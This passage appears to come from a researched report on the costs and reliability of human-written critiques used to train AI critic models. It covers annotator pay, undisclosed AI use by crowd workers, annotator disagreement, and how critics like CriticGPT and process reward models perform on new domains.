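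DeFacto reports enough detail to apply the formula. Most summaries had one annotator, who earned about $1.60 per summary at the midpoint of the pay range, and 71.1% of the summaries had an error. That comes to about $2.25 per faulty summary, before any filtering. The worked example costs roughly 140 times as much because it uses three times as many annotators, who take about six times as long and earn about four times as much per hour, and it discards more of the answers. The price of critiquing one-sentence news summaries is therefore a poor guide to the price of critiquing code.

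Model suggestions can reduce the time it takes to write a critique. In OpenAI's early trial, they cut it from 8.5 minutes per critique to 4.8, but the critiques made with suggestions weren't all human-written.

### What expert annotators earn now

Specialists can now earn much more than the $50 an hour in the example. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters are advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The $310 critique would cost $750 at $120 an hour and $2,500 at $400.

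Advertised maximums are higher than typical pay. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, claimed an average of $86 an hour in January, with listings from $10 to $150, according to Fortune (2026). Later in the year, the average on Mercor's site was $111, according to the Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS). The increase may partly reflect a different mix of jobs. Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that AI developers wanted three to four times as many experts as Mercor could supply.

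Developers pay more for an expert's time than the expert receives. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If the two figures are comparable, clients pay nearly $1.40 for every dollar a contractor receives, and an average hour of a contractor's time costs them about $150.

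Most annotators earn far less than Mercor's experts. AI trainers earn an average of $31 an hour, according to salary data compiled by Mercor. In a survey of data workers by the American union CWA, the median was $15. Rates for general work can fall. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) cites a Business Insider report that Mercor ended a project paying $21 an hour and offered its contractors similar work at $16.

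Paying less per hour or allowing less time doesn't necessarily make a usable critique cheaper. More than half of the workers in the CWA survey who had a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. If rushed annotators miss flaws or write vague comments, f and r fall, which offsets some of the saving.

### Why the cost rises as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, so annotators have to read more answers to find each flaw. The remaining mistakes also tend to be subtler, so each answer takes longer to check and may require someone with more expertise. These effects multiply. The next table keeps three annotators and r = 0.8, and adds one change at a time. The changes are invented, except for the pay in the last row, which is Mercor's average.

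| Situation | f | Minutes per annotator | Hourly pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 | 50 | $50 | $310 |
| Only one answer in ten has a nameable flaw | 0.1 | 50 | $50 | $1,560 |
| Flaws also take twice as long to find | 0.1 | 100 | $50 | $3,130 |
| The work also requires experts | 0.1 | 100 | $111 | $6,940 |

Developers can avoid some of this by asking harder questions. Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and math problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Like tampering, this raises f but takes extra work beforehand. The mistakes, however, are the model's own.

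However, the questions are getting harder to write. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge AI, another data supplier. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour. When a model solves the problem, the expert's paid time has produced nothing to criticise.

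Higher pay may also eventually stop helping. McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to reliably assess models' work. In the formula, f would then approach zero even though the answers still had flaws.

### Whether the annotator wrote the critique

Developers who pay people to write critiques may receive critiques written by a language model instead. OpenAI's summary critiques and DeFacto are fairly safe from this because annotators wrote them before ChatGPT was widely available. Later collections have to rely on rules and checks to keep out model-written critiques.

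The most recent measurement of AI use by crowd workers comes from short surveys rather than critiques. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people for their views on drones and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI. In July and August 2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people, and they had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Even so, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance.

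If a collector had to discard work at the same rates, r in the worked example would fall from 0.8 to about 0.74 on Prolific, and the cost would rise from about $310 to $340. On Mechanical Turk, r would fall to about 0.13 and the cost would rise to about $1,900.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowdworkers for free text. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by models, and the share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience. These figures don't show how many answers were affected, and researchers who noticed none may have missed them. Of the 44, 25 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept at least some without special treatment.

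*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports an older experiment, with data from 2023, on a task closer to writing critiques. Prolific workers summarized scientific abstracts without any instructions about using AI, and the paper estimates that models wrote about a third of 161 summaries.

None of these studies measured experts writing critiques for AI developers. Experts have more to lose if they are caught using AI, but their task is tedious and a model can do it quickly. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report from early 2026, cites a Mercor spokeswoman as saying that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, but it gives no rate.

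Annotators who use a language model without disclosing it undermine the reason for hiring several people. Wang and colleagues wanted three pieces of feedback per answer partly because different people notice different problems. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected model-written answers covered more themes than the others but were more alike in meaning. So three annotators who consult the same model may add little to what one would have written. If their verdicts are also alike, a filter that keeps the annotators who agree most will favour them over someone who judged the answer independently.

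### Preventing and detecting model use

The simplest precaution is to forbid annotators to use AI, as HelpSteer3's rules did. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with four of 50 who weren't asked. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the request had no effect. In the 2023 experiments, directly asking workers not to use AI and showing them the text as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%.

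Technical barriers to model use have side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a model. Another 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" or "no" to open questions. Disabling pasting also removes the best evidence of model use. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) takes a milder approach. It banned AI, blocked known browser agents (programs that can fill in a web page for the user) and flagged annotators who copied the text, but acknowledges that no protocol could rule out AI use completely.

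Working speed is an unreliable sign of model use. Of the 44 researchers who had seen model use, 28 cited unusually fast work as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, a median of about ten minutes versus six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent them from using AI. Such monitoring is easier to justify for someone who works on a project for months than for someone who takes a five-minute survey.

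Automatic detectors don't reliably show whether a person wrote a text either. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. One classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, and the other classed 5%. They differed mostly over reviews that a person might have drafted and a model polished. A critique dataset would have the same problem, since an expert may find a flaw and ask a model to describe it clearly, and the finished text wouldn't show that the judgment was human.

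### The case for model-written critiques

If annotators may be using models anyway, a developer could save money by asking a model directly. Suppose a model writes a critique for 10 cents, half the answers have flaws, and only a fifth of the critiques of flawed answers are usable. One critique in ten is then usable, so each usable critique costs $1. If a person earning $50 an hour spends five minutes checking each critique to find the usable ones, the cost rises to about $43. This is still much less than $310, but most of it pays for human checking.

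*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* acknowledges that model-written critiques are cheaper and easier to produce in bulk, but warns that they often contain flaws, which limit the critic trained on them and pass errors on to it. Omissions are harder to correct than false claims, which a checker can reject. If a model always misses a certain kind of flaw in answers, none of its critiques will point it out, and the new critic will learn to accept answers that have it.

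People overlook some kinds of flaws too, as CriticGPT's human reviewers showed, but different people tend to overlook different ones, and some notice flaws that the model doesn't.

This suggests paying people only for critiques of flaws that models miss, but those critiques are the most expensive. If half of all answers have a nameable flaw and a model already finds 80% of those flaws, a person can add a new critique for only one answer in ten. With the other figures from the worked example, each new critique would cost about $1,560.

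## Why annotators disagree about what counts as a flaw

Paying several people to critique the same answer protects against one person's mistakes, but their critiques often conflict. OpenAI's labelers, for example, agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared two critiques. The best way for a developer to handle a conflict depends on why the annotators disagree.

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short advertisements that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. In one description, a hotel in Dubai is five minutes' walk from the Mall of the Emirates, 7 km from Dubai Marina and 30 minutes' drive from the airport. Suppose a model turned this description into the sentence: "A local gem, 25 minutes from the airport and a short stroll from the mall and Dubai Marina." Two annotators, A and B, could disagree about the sentence for four reasons.

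| Cause | Dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator missed the flaw | A marks "Dubai Marina", because 7 km is not a short stroll. B didn't check the distance. | A second look, or a record of the flaw |
| They set different thresholds of severity | Both see that 30 minutes became 25. A calls it an error, and B thinks it too small to matter. | A rule about how large a difference counts |
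| They read the task differently | A marks "local gem" because the description doesn't support it. B assumes that advertisements may contain praise. | Clearer instructions |
| They have different preferences | A wants the mall mentioned first. B likes the sentence as it is. | Nothing, though instructions can exclude such objections |

A reference flaw helps mainly with the first dispute. If someone had planted the marina error and recorded it, B could not have overlooked it, which may partly explain why CriticGPT's contractors agreed more often about code with a known bug. But the record would not settle whether five minutes matter or whether praise is allowed. Expertise has similar limits. A travel agent might spot the marina error at once and still be as strict or lenient as anyone else about the driving time.

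A developer can often find out why two annotators disagree by showing each the other's critique. If one says "I missed that", the disagreement came from inattention. If that annotator had noticed the issue but thought it trivial, the two have different thresholds for what counts as a flaw.

### How often two people mark the same words

Marking the exact words that contain an error is a stricter test of annotator agreement than judging the whole text. Researchers usually treat one annotator's marks as the reference and calculate the F1 of the other's. If each marks ten passages and five overlap, F1 is 0.5.

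For the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues recruited 124 native English speakers through Prolific. Each person checked eight advertisements, so two people checked each of the 496 in the sample. They marked information as incorrect, misleading (taken out of context) or non-checkable (absent from the description). The table shows the F1 between the two groups of annotators.

| Hotel descriptions | Any error type | Same error type |
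|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Shorter | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that when two people marked overlapping words, they chose the same error type about 59% of the time for longer descriptions and 37% for shorter ones. With only three types, two people choosing at random in the same proportions would match at least a third of the time, so agreement on type for the shorter descriptions was close to chance.

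In Schmidtová and colleagues' study, much of the disagreement came from poor work rather than differences of opinion. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, one of which was a claim that the hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Experts at the travel company trivago examined 60 of the marked passages and found no real error in 32. The researchers suspect that people marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the description. After spending nearly £800, they concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgments.

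Professional translators agree more often, but still not very often. Translation researchers commonly use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method in which professionals mark each error and give it a type and a severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) analysed English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations that had three independent rounds of MQM annotation. It measured how well the rounds agreed with each other and with four language models. The last column gives the best result from any of the four models.

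| What had to match | F1 between people | F1 between people and the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap between marked passages | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Overlap, both marked major | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Overlap, both marked minor | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Wrong for the context | 0.07 | 0.06 |
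| Text with no errors | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The 0.51 is generous, because an overlap of one character counted as agreement. Annotators agreed more about major errors than minor ones, and they seldom agreed that a text had no errors. Many texts were several paragraphs long, and one annotator's objection to a comma could prevent agreement on "no errors". The "no errors" labels would therefore be especially unreliable for teaching a critic model when not to criticize.

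Agreement scores don't measure correctness, so Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, checked 108 annotations themselves. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test had marked these as errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. The researchers judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct, 17 labelled with the wrong error type and 31 simply wrong, and couldn't decide about the other 7.

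Language models did about as well, with 49.5% of their marks correct, although half of that sample came from another task, identifying propaganda techniques. The models' correct marks overlapped with the crowdworkers' by only 24%, or 51% ignoring error type. A developer who used the crowdworkers' marks as the answer key would therefore have counted many correct criticisms as false alarms.

### Flaws that one annotator missed

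*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that many disagreements between annotators were oversights. The researchers marked phrases in which a language model contradicts or supports a user's claim. These phrases aren't flaws, but finding them requires a similar search, since answers averaged 47 lines and only two or three of those lines contradicted the user. While developing their instructions, the researchers noticed that when annotators disagreed, often one had missed a phrase the other had seen, but later accepted it. They don't say how often this happened.

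In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured how a second review changes error annotations. Professional translators marked errors in news translations, then reviewed their own marks, a colleague's or an automatic system's, without knowing whose they were. They could delete, change or add marks. The ranges in the table cover two language pairs, and both columns are percentages of the number of marks from the first pass.

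| Source of the first marks | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 25–29% | 174–202% |

The first row is the best evidence of oversight, since a translator presumably applies much the same standards both times. Even experienced professionals missed errors that they recognised on rereading. The translators also deleted about twice as many of a colleague's marks as of their own. The difference of 11 to 14 percentage points gives a rough idea of how often two people disagree about whether something is an error after both have seen it.

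People also accept incorrect criticisms. Riley and colleagues attached false "major error" marks to random words that none of three translators had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%, while the median reviewer kept 9% in one language pair and 14% in the other. Some annotators who say they missed a flaw may therefore just be deferring to a colleague.

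The second look only modestly increased agreement between separate groups of translators, raising their F1 over marked characters from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors that people missed twice, but much of it probably comes from differences in standards.

### Strictness, instructions and taste

Professionals with the same training still differ in strictness. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted MQM for machine translation, counting most major errors as five points and most minor ones as one. Six translators assessed each of two language pairs, doing similar amounts of work. Among those assessing translations into German, the most lenient gave 15% fewer error points than average and the strictest 23% more. For Chinese to English, the range was 29% below average to 26% above.

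The differences were larger for particular kinds of error. One of the Chinese-to-English translators gave 3.4 times as many points as a colleague for fluency errors, such as poor grammar. The translators hadn't all read the same documents, which may explain part of the gap.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) provide good evidence that careful, consistent annotators can still disagree about the same material. They had three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects decide whether YouTube comments were sexist. All nine annotators scored at least 95% on clear test cases, and when they saw a comment a second time, they repeated their earlier verdict 93% of the time on average. Yet one Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist, while another called 55% of the same comments sexist. The gap might be smaller for critiques, because judgments of sexism depend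 more on values than judgments of a summary's accuracy do.

It can be hard to tell whether two annotators disagree because one is stricter or because they have different preferences. One test is to compare what each annotator flags. If they differ only in strictness, the strict annotator should also flag nearly everything the lenient one does. If each objects to things that the other likes, changing how strict they are won't make them agree.

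Clear instructions can remove disagreement about the task almost completely. Almaghout and colleagues also examined translations that were supposed to be in Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. The instructions were to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. People followed this rule and agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90. The four models had the same instructions but gave the translations high scores because the meaning was right. Without the rule, people might well have disagreed about whether an accurate translation in the wrong variety was good.

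Researchers can also raise agreement by simplifying the task. *Pushback in a Haystack* began with seven types of phrase and ended with four. Annotators had struggled, for instance, to separate general praise ("that's great") from praise for the user's thinking ("insightful"), and merging these types lost little. It also dropped technical statements that contradicted the user without openly saying so, because the annotators lacked the knowledge to recognise them. Leaving out flaws that annotators can't recognise would also raise agreement in a critique dataset, but those are the flaws that people most need help with.

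Final agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.89 across five languages. But outside English, both annotators had first seen labels from the lead annotator, so their judgments weren't fully independent.

Disagreements about taste are harder to deal with. Freitag and colleagues gave translators a third severity level, "neutral", worth zero points, for purely subjective opinions. This let annotators record a preference without lowering the translation's score, but they still had to recognise it as a preference. One translator frequently marked style as awkward, while another rarely did.

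Annotators with more expertise may have different preferences. Freitag and colleagues had crowdworkers and professionals rate ten translations on the same seven-point scale. One was by a human translator who had deliberately paraphrased as much as possible. Crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, while professionals ranked it third, ahead of all the machine translations. The researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. If so, hiring more crowdworkers would have made the ranking more stable without removing the bias.

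### What happens when three people check one answer

Suppose three annotators check an answer that has one hidden flaw, and each has a 27% chance of noticing it, the rate for OpenAI's unaided labelers. If they work independently, there is a 61% chance that at least one notices it, but the chance that at least two do is only

3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³ ≈ 0.18

How the developer combines the judgments therefore strongly affects whether the dataset records the flaw. It also affects false alarms. Suppose each annotator also has a 10% chance of making the same false claim, such as saying that a correct date is wrong. For verification, assume that another person reviews each claim and keeps 80% of the correct claims and 20% of the false ones, which is close to what Riley and colleagues' translators did.

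| Rule | Hidden flaw recorded | False claim recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (at least two of three) | 18% | 3% |
| Union (anything that anyone noticed) | 61% | 27% |
| Union followed by verification | 49% | 5% |
| Agreement filter (all three must agree) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Keep all judgments | In 27% of judgments | In 10% of judgments |

These figures assume that every hidden flaw is equally hard to see, but some are probably much harder than others. If annotators notice each flaw in one half 54% of the time and never notice those in the other half, the average is still 27%, but a majority now finds 28% of the flaws and the union finds 45%. No rule for combining annotations can recover the flaws that nobody notices.

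#### Majority vote

A majority vote works well when most annotators are right. It removes one person's careless mistakes and unusual tastes, along with most false alarms. It also settles differences in strictness reasonably well, because the outcome follows the annotator in the middle.

Majority voting does harm, however, when most people miss a flaw, and adding annotators makes it worse. With three annotators, the chance that a majority notices the hidden flaw is 18%, so the dataset would label the answer flawless 82% of the time. With five, that chance falls to 13%, although the chance that at least one annotator notices the flaw rises to 79%. A critic trained on such labels learns to criticise only the obvious flaws.

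Voting is also awkward to apply to written critiques. If three annotators each object to a different sentence, they all consider the answer flawed, but no single criticism has a majority. The developer can record that the answer is flawed but has no agreed critique for the model to imitate.

#### Union followed by verification

Pooling everyone's criticisms works well for flaws that people overlook, because only one person has to find each flaw. But unless someone checks the criticisms, pooling also keeps every annotator's mistakes. In the hotel study, more than half of the marks examined contained no error, so pooling would have produced a dataset full of false alarms, and a critic trained on it would have learned to invent flaws.

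Verification removes many of these, and checking one specific claim is usually easier than searching a whole text. But reviewers save little time if they also look for new errors. In a study by Riley and colleagues, translators needed only 2% to 12% less time to review an automatic system's marks than to mark a text from scratch.

Nitpicks are likely to pass verification because they are true. If the reviewer only checks whether the drive takes 25 or 30 minutes, the complaint about the five-minute difference goes into the dataset, and the critic learns to make similar ones. The reviewer must also judge whether each flaw matters, so the result depends on that person's threshold. The translator who kept 79% of the false marks would be a poor choice of reviewer, so developers should test reviewers with planted false claims.

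#### Agreement filters

An agreement filter discards cases where annotators disagree, or discards the annotators who disagree with the rest, as HelpSteer3's filter did. Developers use such filters to remove careless work and confusing examples. These filters are easiest to justify when the annotators are unreliable and the flaws are easy to see.

When annotators agree unanimously about an answer with a hidden flaw, they have usually all missed it. In the example, all three notice the flaw 2% of the time and all three miss it 39% of the time. If the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, about 59% of the flawed answers are discarded, and 95% of those that remain are labeled "flawless". Measured agreement is then perfect, but the critic learns to pass subtle flaws with even more confidence than it would from a majority vote.

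#### Keeping all judgments

The developer can also keep every judgment and train the model to predict how annotators divide. For a classifier, this can mean training on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who gave each label. If one annotator in three calls an answer flawed, the target is one third instead of zero. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared soft labels with majority labels for two Arabic language models. Both methods predicted the majority's verdict about equally well, with an average F1 of 0.774 for soft labels and 0.765 for majority labels. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones.

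A dataset can preserve disagreement by keeping each annotator's written critique as a separate example, including reports that found nothing wrong. The critic can then learn an objection that only a quarter of annotators would make, and a developer who generates many critiques may see it. But a subtle error noticed by 27% of annotators looks the same in the data as a personal dislike shared by 27%. Adding annotators would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't separate the two.

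Some researchers instead train a model to predict each annotator's verdict separately. Bazaid and Zubiaga did this for their nine annotators. Like training on soft labels, it predicted the majority's verdict about as well as training on majority labels did, but neither method reliably identified which comments people would disagree about.

A critic trained this way would learn individual tastes, which is useful if the developer trusts a particular expert's judgment or wants critiques that suit a particular reader. This training is practical only when each annotator has judged many answers. HelpSteer3 had more than 7,000 annotators for about 82,000 answers, so even with five annotators per answer, the average person reviewed fewer than 60.

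## How well trained critics work in new domains

Developers rarely use a critic on exactly the kind of work its training data covered. They may use it on longer documents, naturally occurring flaws instead of planted ones, a different task, or work too hard for the annotators to judge. The tests of OpenAI's two critics include an example of each.

| What changes | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
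| Length | Summaries of passages of up to 2,048 tokens | Summaries of passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens |
| Origin of the flaws | Mostly bugs that contractors inserted | Bugs that ChatGPT made itself |
| Task | Python code | ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of requests, mostly not about code |
| Difficulty | Code that contractors could review, often with a description of the bug | Competition problems whose solutions contractors struggled to judge |

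### Longer passages

Saunders and colleagues trained their summary critic on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. They ran their main assistance experiment on passages up to nearly twice as long, because they expected critiques to help people more when there was more text to search. They noticed no decline in critique quality but gave no figures.

In the experiment, labelers found more of the planted flaws with the critic's help than without it, so the critic was still useful on longer passages, though it may have been better on shorter ones. A direct test would be to add irrelevant paragraphs to a passage and check whether the critic still finds the same flaws. The longest passages were about 2,900 words, far shorter than the books and codebases that motivated the research.

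### Natural bugs instead of inserted ones

CriticGPT was trained mainly on code in which contractors had inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs, at least for the version without the search procedure. They report that this version had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

They don't list these types. One plausible type is code that works but solves the wrong problem. A contractor editing a working program can easily change a condition or a boundary, but would have to rewrite much of the program to make it solve a different problem. A critic trained on such edits would have few chances to learn that misreading the request matters, and raters might mark down comments unrelated to the planted bug.

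The search procedure, which makes the critic comment on more passages, generally improved results on both planted and natural bugs. This suggests that training had made CriticGPT less likely to mention some errors, though it could still find them. On natural bugs, CriticGPT also beat a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so at least part of what it learned from the planted bugs carried over.

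The size of the loss is hard to measure. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but they preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 62.8% of the time on natural bugs. Much of that difference could come from the human reviewers, who wrote comprehensive critiques more often when the bugs were natural and therefore easier to spot. The comparison with ChatGPT avoids this problem, but McAleese and colleagues used a different measure for each kind of bug. For inserted bugs, they measured whether a critique mentioned one particular bug, and for natural bugs, whether it covered every serious problem.

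The way they chose models may also have contributed. For most of the project, they measured progress mainly by how many inserted bugs a critic caught. If they kept the versions that caught the most, they would have favoured critics that specialised in inserted bugs.

### Answers outside programming

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, most of which is unrelated to code. They selected answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" and generated one critique of each. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially.

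For comparison, second contractors rated "flawless" answers without any critiques and gave only 6% of them similarly poor ratings. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general, so the difference does not mean that CriticGPT made reviewers four times as good at finding problems.

Suppose a second contractor would notice a problem in 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers without help. If CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including all 60, contractors would find a problem in 24% of the flagged answers even without reading the critiques. CriticGPT would then be good at selecting flawed answers, but its critiques wouldn't have helped contractors find the flaws. If it flags 800 answers, selection can explain a rate of at most 7.5%, so most of the 24% must come from the critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers CriticGPT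 flagged.

The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors that good answers were bad, just as some translators in Riley and colleagues' study accepted false error marks. The experiment didn't measure how often this happened. A better test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of contractors, show the critiques to only one, and have experts check the problems each group reported.

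Even so, the result shows that CriticGPT had some use outside code, the domain it was trained on. McAleese and colleagues say it identified hundreds of errors in answers that a person had already approved. They also had a reward model trained to score critiques. When they prioritised answers whose critiques scored highly, contractors found more problems and saw fewer hallucinated ones.

It is less clear how much of this success came from the code critiques, because the experiment did not include critiques of the same answers by ChatGPT without CriticGPT's training. ChatGPT could already write useful critiques when prompted, so it might have found many of the same errors. The published 24% also combines code and other tasks, so the rate for non-code answers alone could be higher or lower.

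### Competition problems

The clearest failure came on difficult programming problems. McAleese and colleagues used a collection similar to DeepMind's Code Contests, in which tests show whether a solution works. They sampled ChatGPT repeatedly to get pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code.

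The critiques made only a small, statistically insignificant difference. The contractors' own accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, so they had plenty of room to benefit from help.

This test is more demanding than the others because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the critiques. Finding a bug also isn't enough if the critic objects to both solutions, because the contractor still has to work out which objection is true or more serious. OpenAI's earlier attempt to help labelers choose between two summaries had also shown no clear benefit.

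McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce the correct solutions, while the critic had one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. The null result therefore applies to a weak version of the method, and they expected more capable critics to do better.

Better answers can be hard to criticise even when the task is familiar. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested language models on answers of different quality across nine tasks, including translation, summarising, mathematics and programming. Models had the most trouble criticising high-quality answers, which contain many subtle errors. Subtle errors were harder to criticise than obvious ones, but easier to correct than complex ones. Failing to mention an error was among the most common faults in the models' feedback.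 A critic trained on the mistakes of today's models may therefore struggle with the mistakes of later models.

### Human labels for steps in mathematics

Mathematics allows a more exact test of how well critics handle harder problems. PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released in 2023, contains roughly 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written solutions. The problems come from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Annotators marked each step as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). The labels don't include written critiques, so a model trained on them learns to recognise a wrong step but not to explain it. Such a model is called a process reward model because it scores the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer.

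*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these models could find errors in new solutions. Its 3,400 test cases pair problems from four sources, ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads, with solutions by 12 models. For each solution, the model being tested must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none.

One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution begins well:

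1. It recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°.
2. It subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 208°.
3. It claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. It concludes that this equals cos 28°, which would make n equal to 28.

The first mistake is in the third step, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct answer is 152. The fourth step follows from the third, so whether it counts as wrong is debatable. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error to avoid such disputes.

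Their main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. They call it F1, although that name usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model that approves everything scores zero, because its accuracy on the faulty solutions is zero. The next table gives this score for some of the models.

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
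|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B, automatic labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork, 7B, labelling method not stated | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

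The model trained on human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd and two similar models, which averaged 28.4 and 26.6. It was trained on problems at the level of MATH, and its score on the hardest set was about 70% of its MATH score. Before training it, Zheng and colleagues removed every PRM800K problem that also appeared in their test, so it can't have memorised the answers.

These models differ in their base model as well as the source of their labels, since the two similar to Math-Shepherd started from Llama 3.1. Skywork's model is a closer match to the PRM800K model because both were built on Qwen2.5-Math. It did slightly better than the PRM800K model on school arithmetic and less than half as well on Omni-MATH. However, Zheng and colleagues turned Skywork's scores into verdicts using the cut-off that worked best on school arithmetic, and a different cut-off might have narrowed the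 gap on harder problems.

### Why automatic step labels get worse on hard problems

Zheng and colleagues suggest a convincing reason why automatic labels are weak. Math-Shepherd estimates how often a model reaches the correct final answer when it continues from a given step, and labels the step correct if the model often succeeds. This needs no human judgment of the steps, but it fails when a model makes a mistake and reaches the right answer anyway.

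Experts found mistakes in the reasoning of 3.5% of school arithmetic solutions with correct final answers. The rate was 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Automatic labels are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people would most like to replace human annotators. The labels also depend on which model continues the solution, since a stronger model can recover from a mistake that a weaker one can't.

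Human labels also have limits on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise, but even they often hesitated over competition problems. The researchers gave them reference solutions to help. Each solution started with three annotators, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three annotators never agreed.

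Among the faulty solutions kept in *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators had all agreed on 66.7% for school arithmetic but only 47.8% for Omni-MATH. The discarded cases may include many that were too hard for the annotators to judge. *ProcessBench* is therefore good evidence of how critics perform on problems harder than those in the training data, but not on problems that experts can't judge.

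Later work suggests that a larger or better-chosen dataset can make up for a lack of human labels. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports that the PRM800K model was trained on 264,000 examples. A related Qwen model trained on 1.8 million examples, probably labelled mostly automatically, scored higher on *ProcessBench*. In the same paper, a model trained on automatically built data selected for uncertainty outperformed models trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labelled examples.

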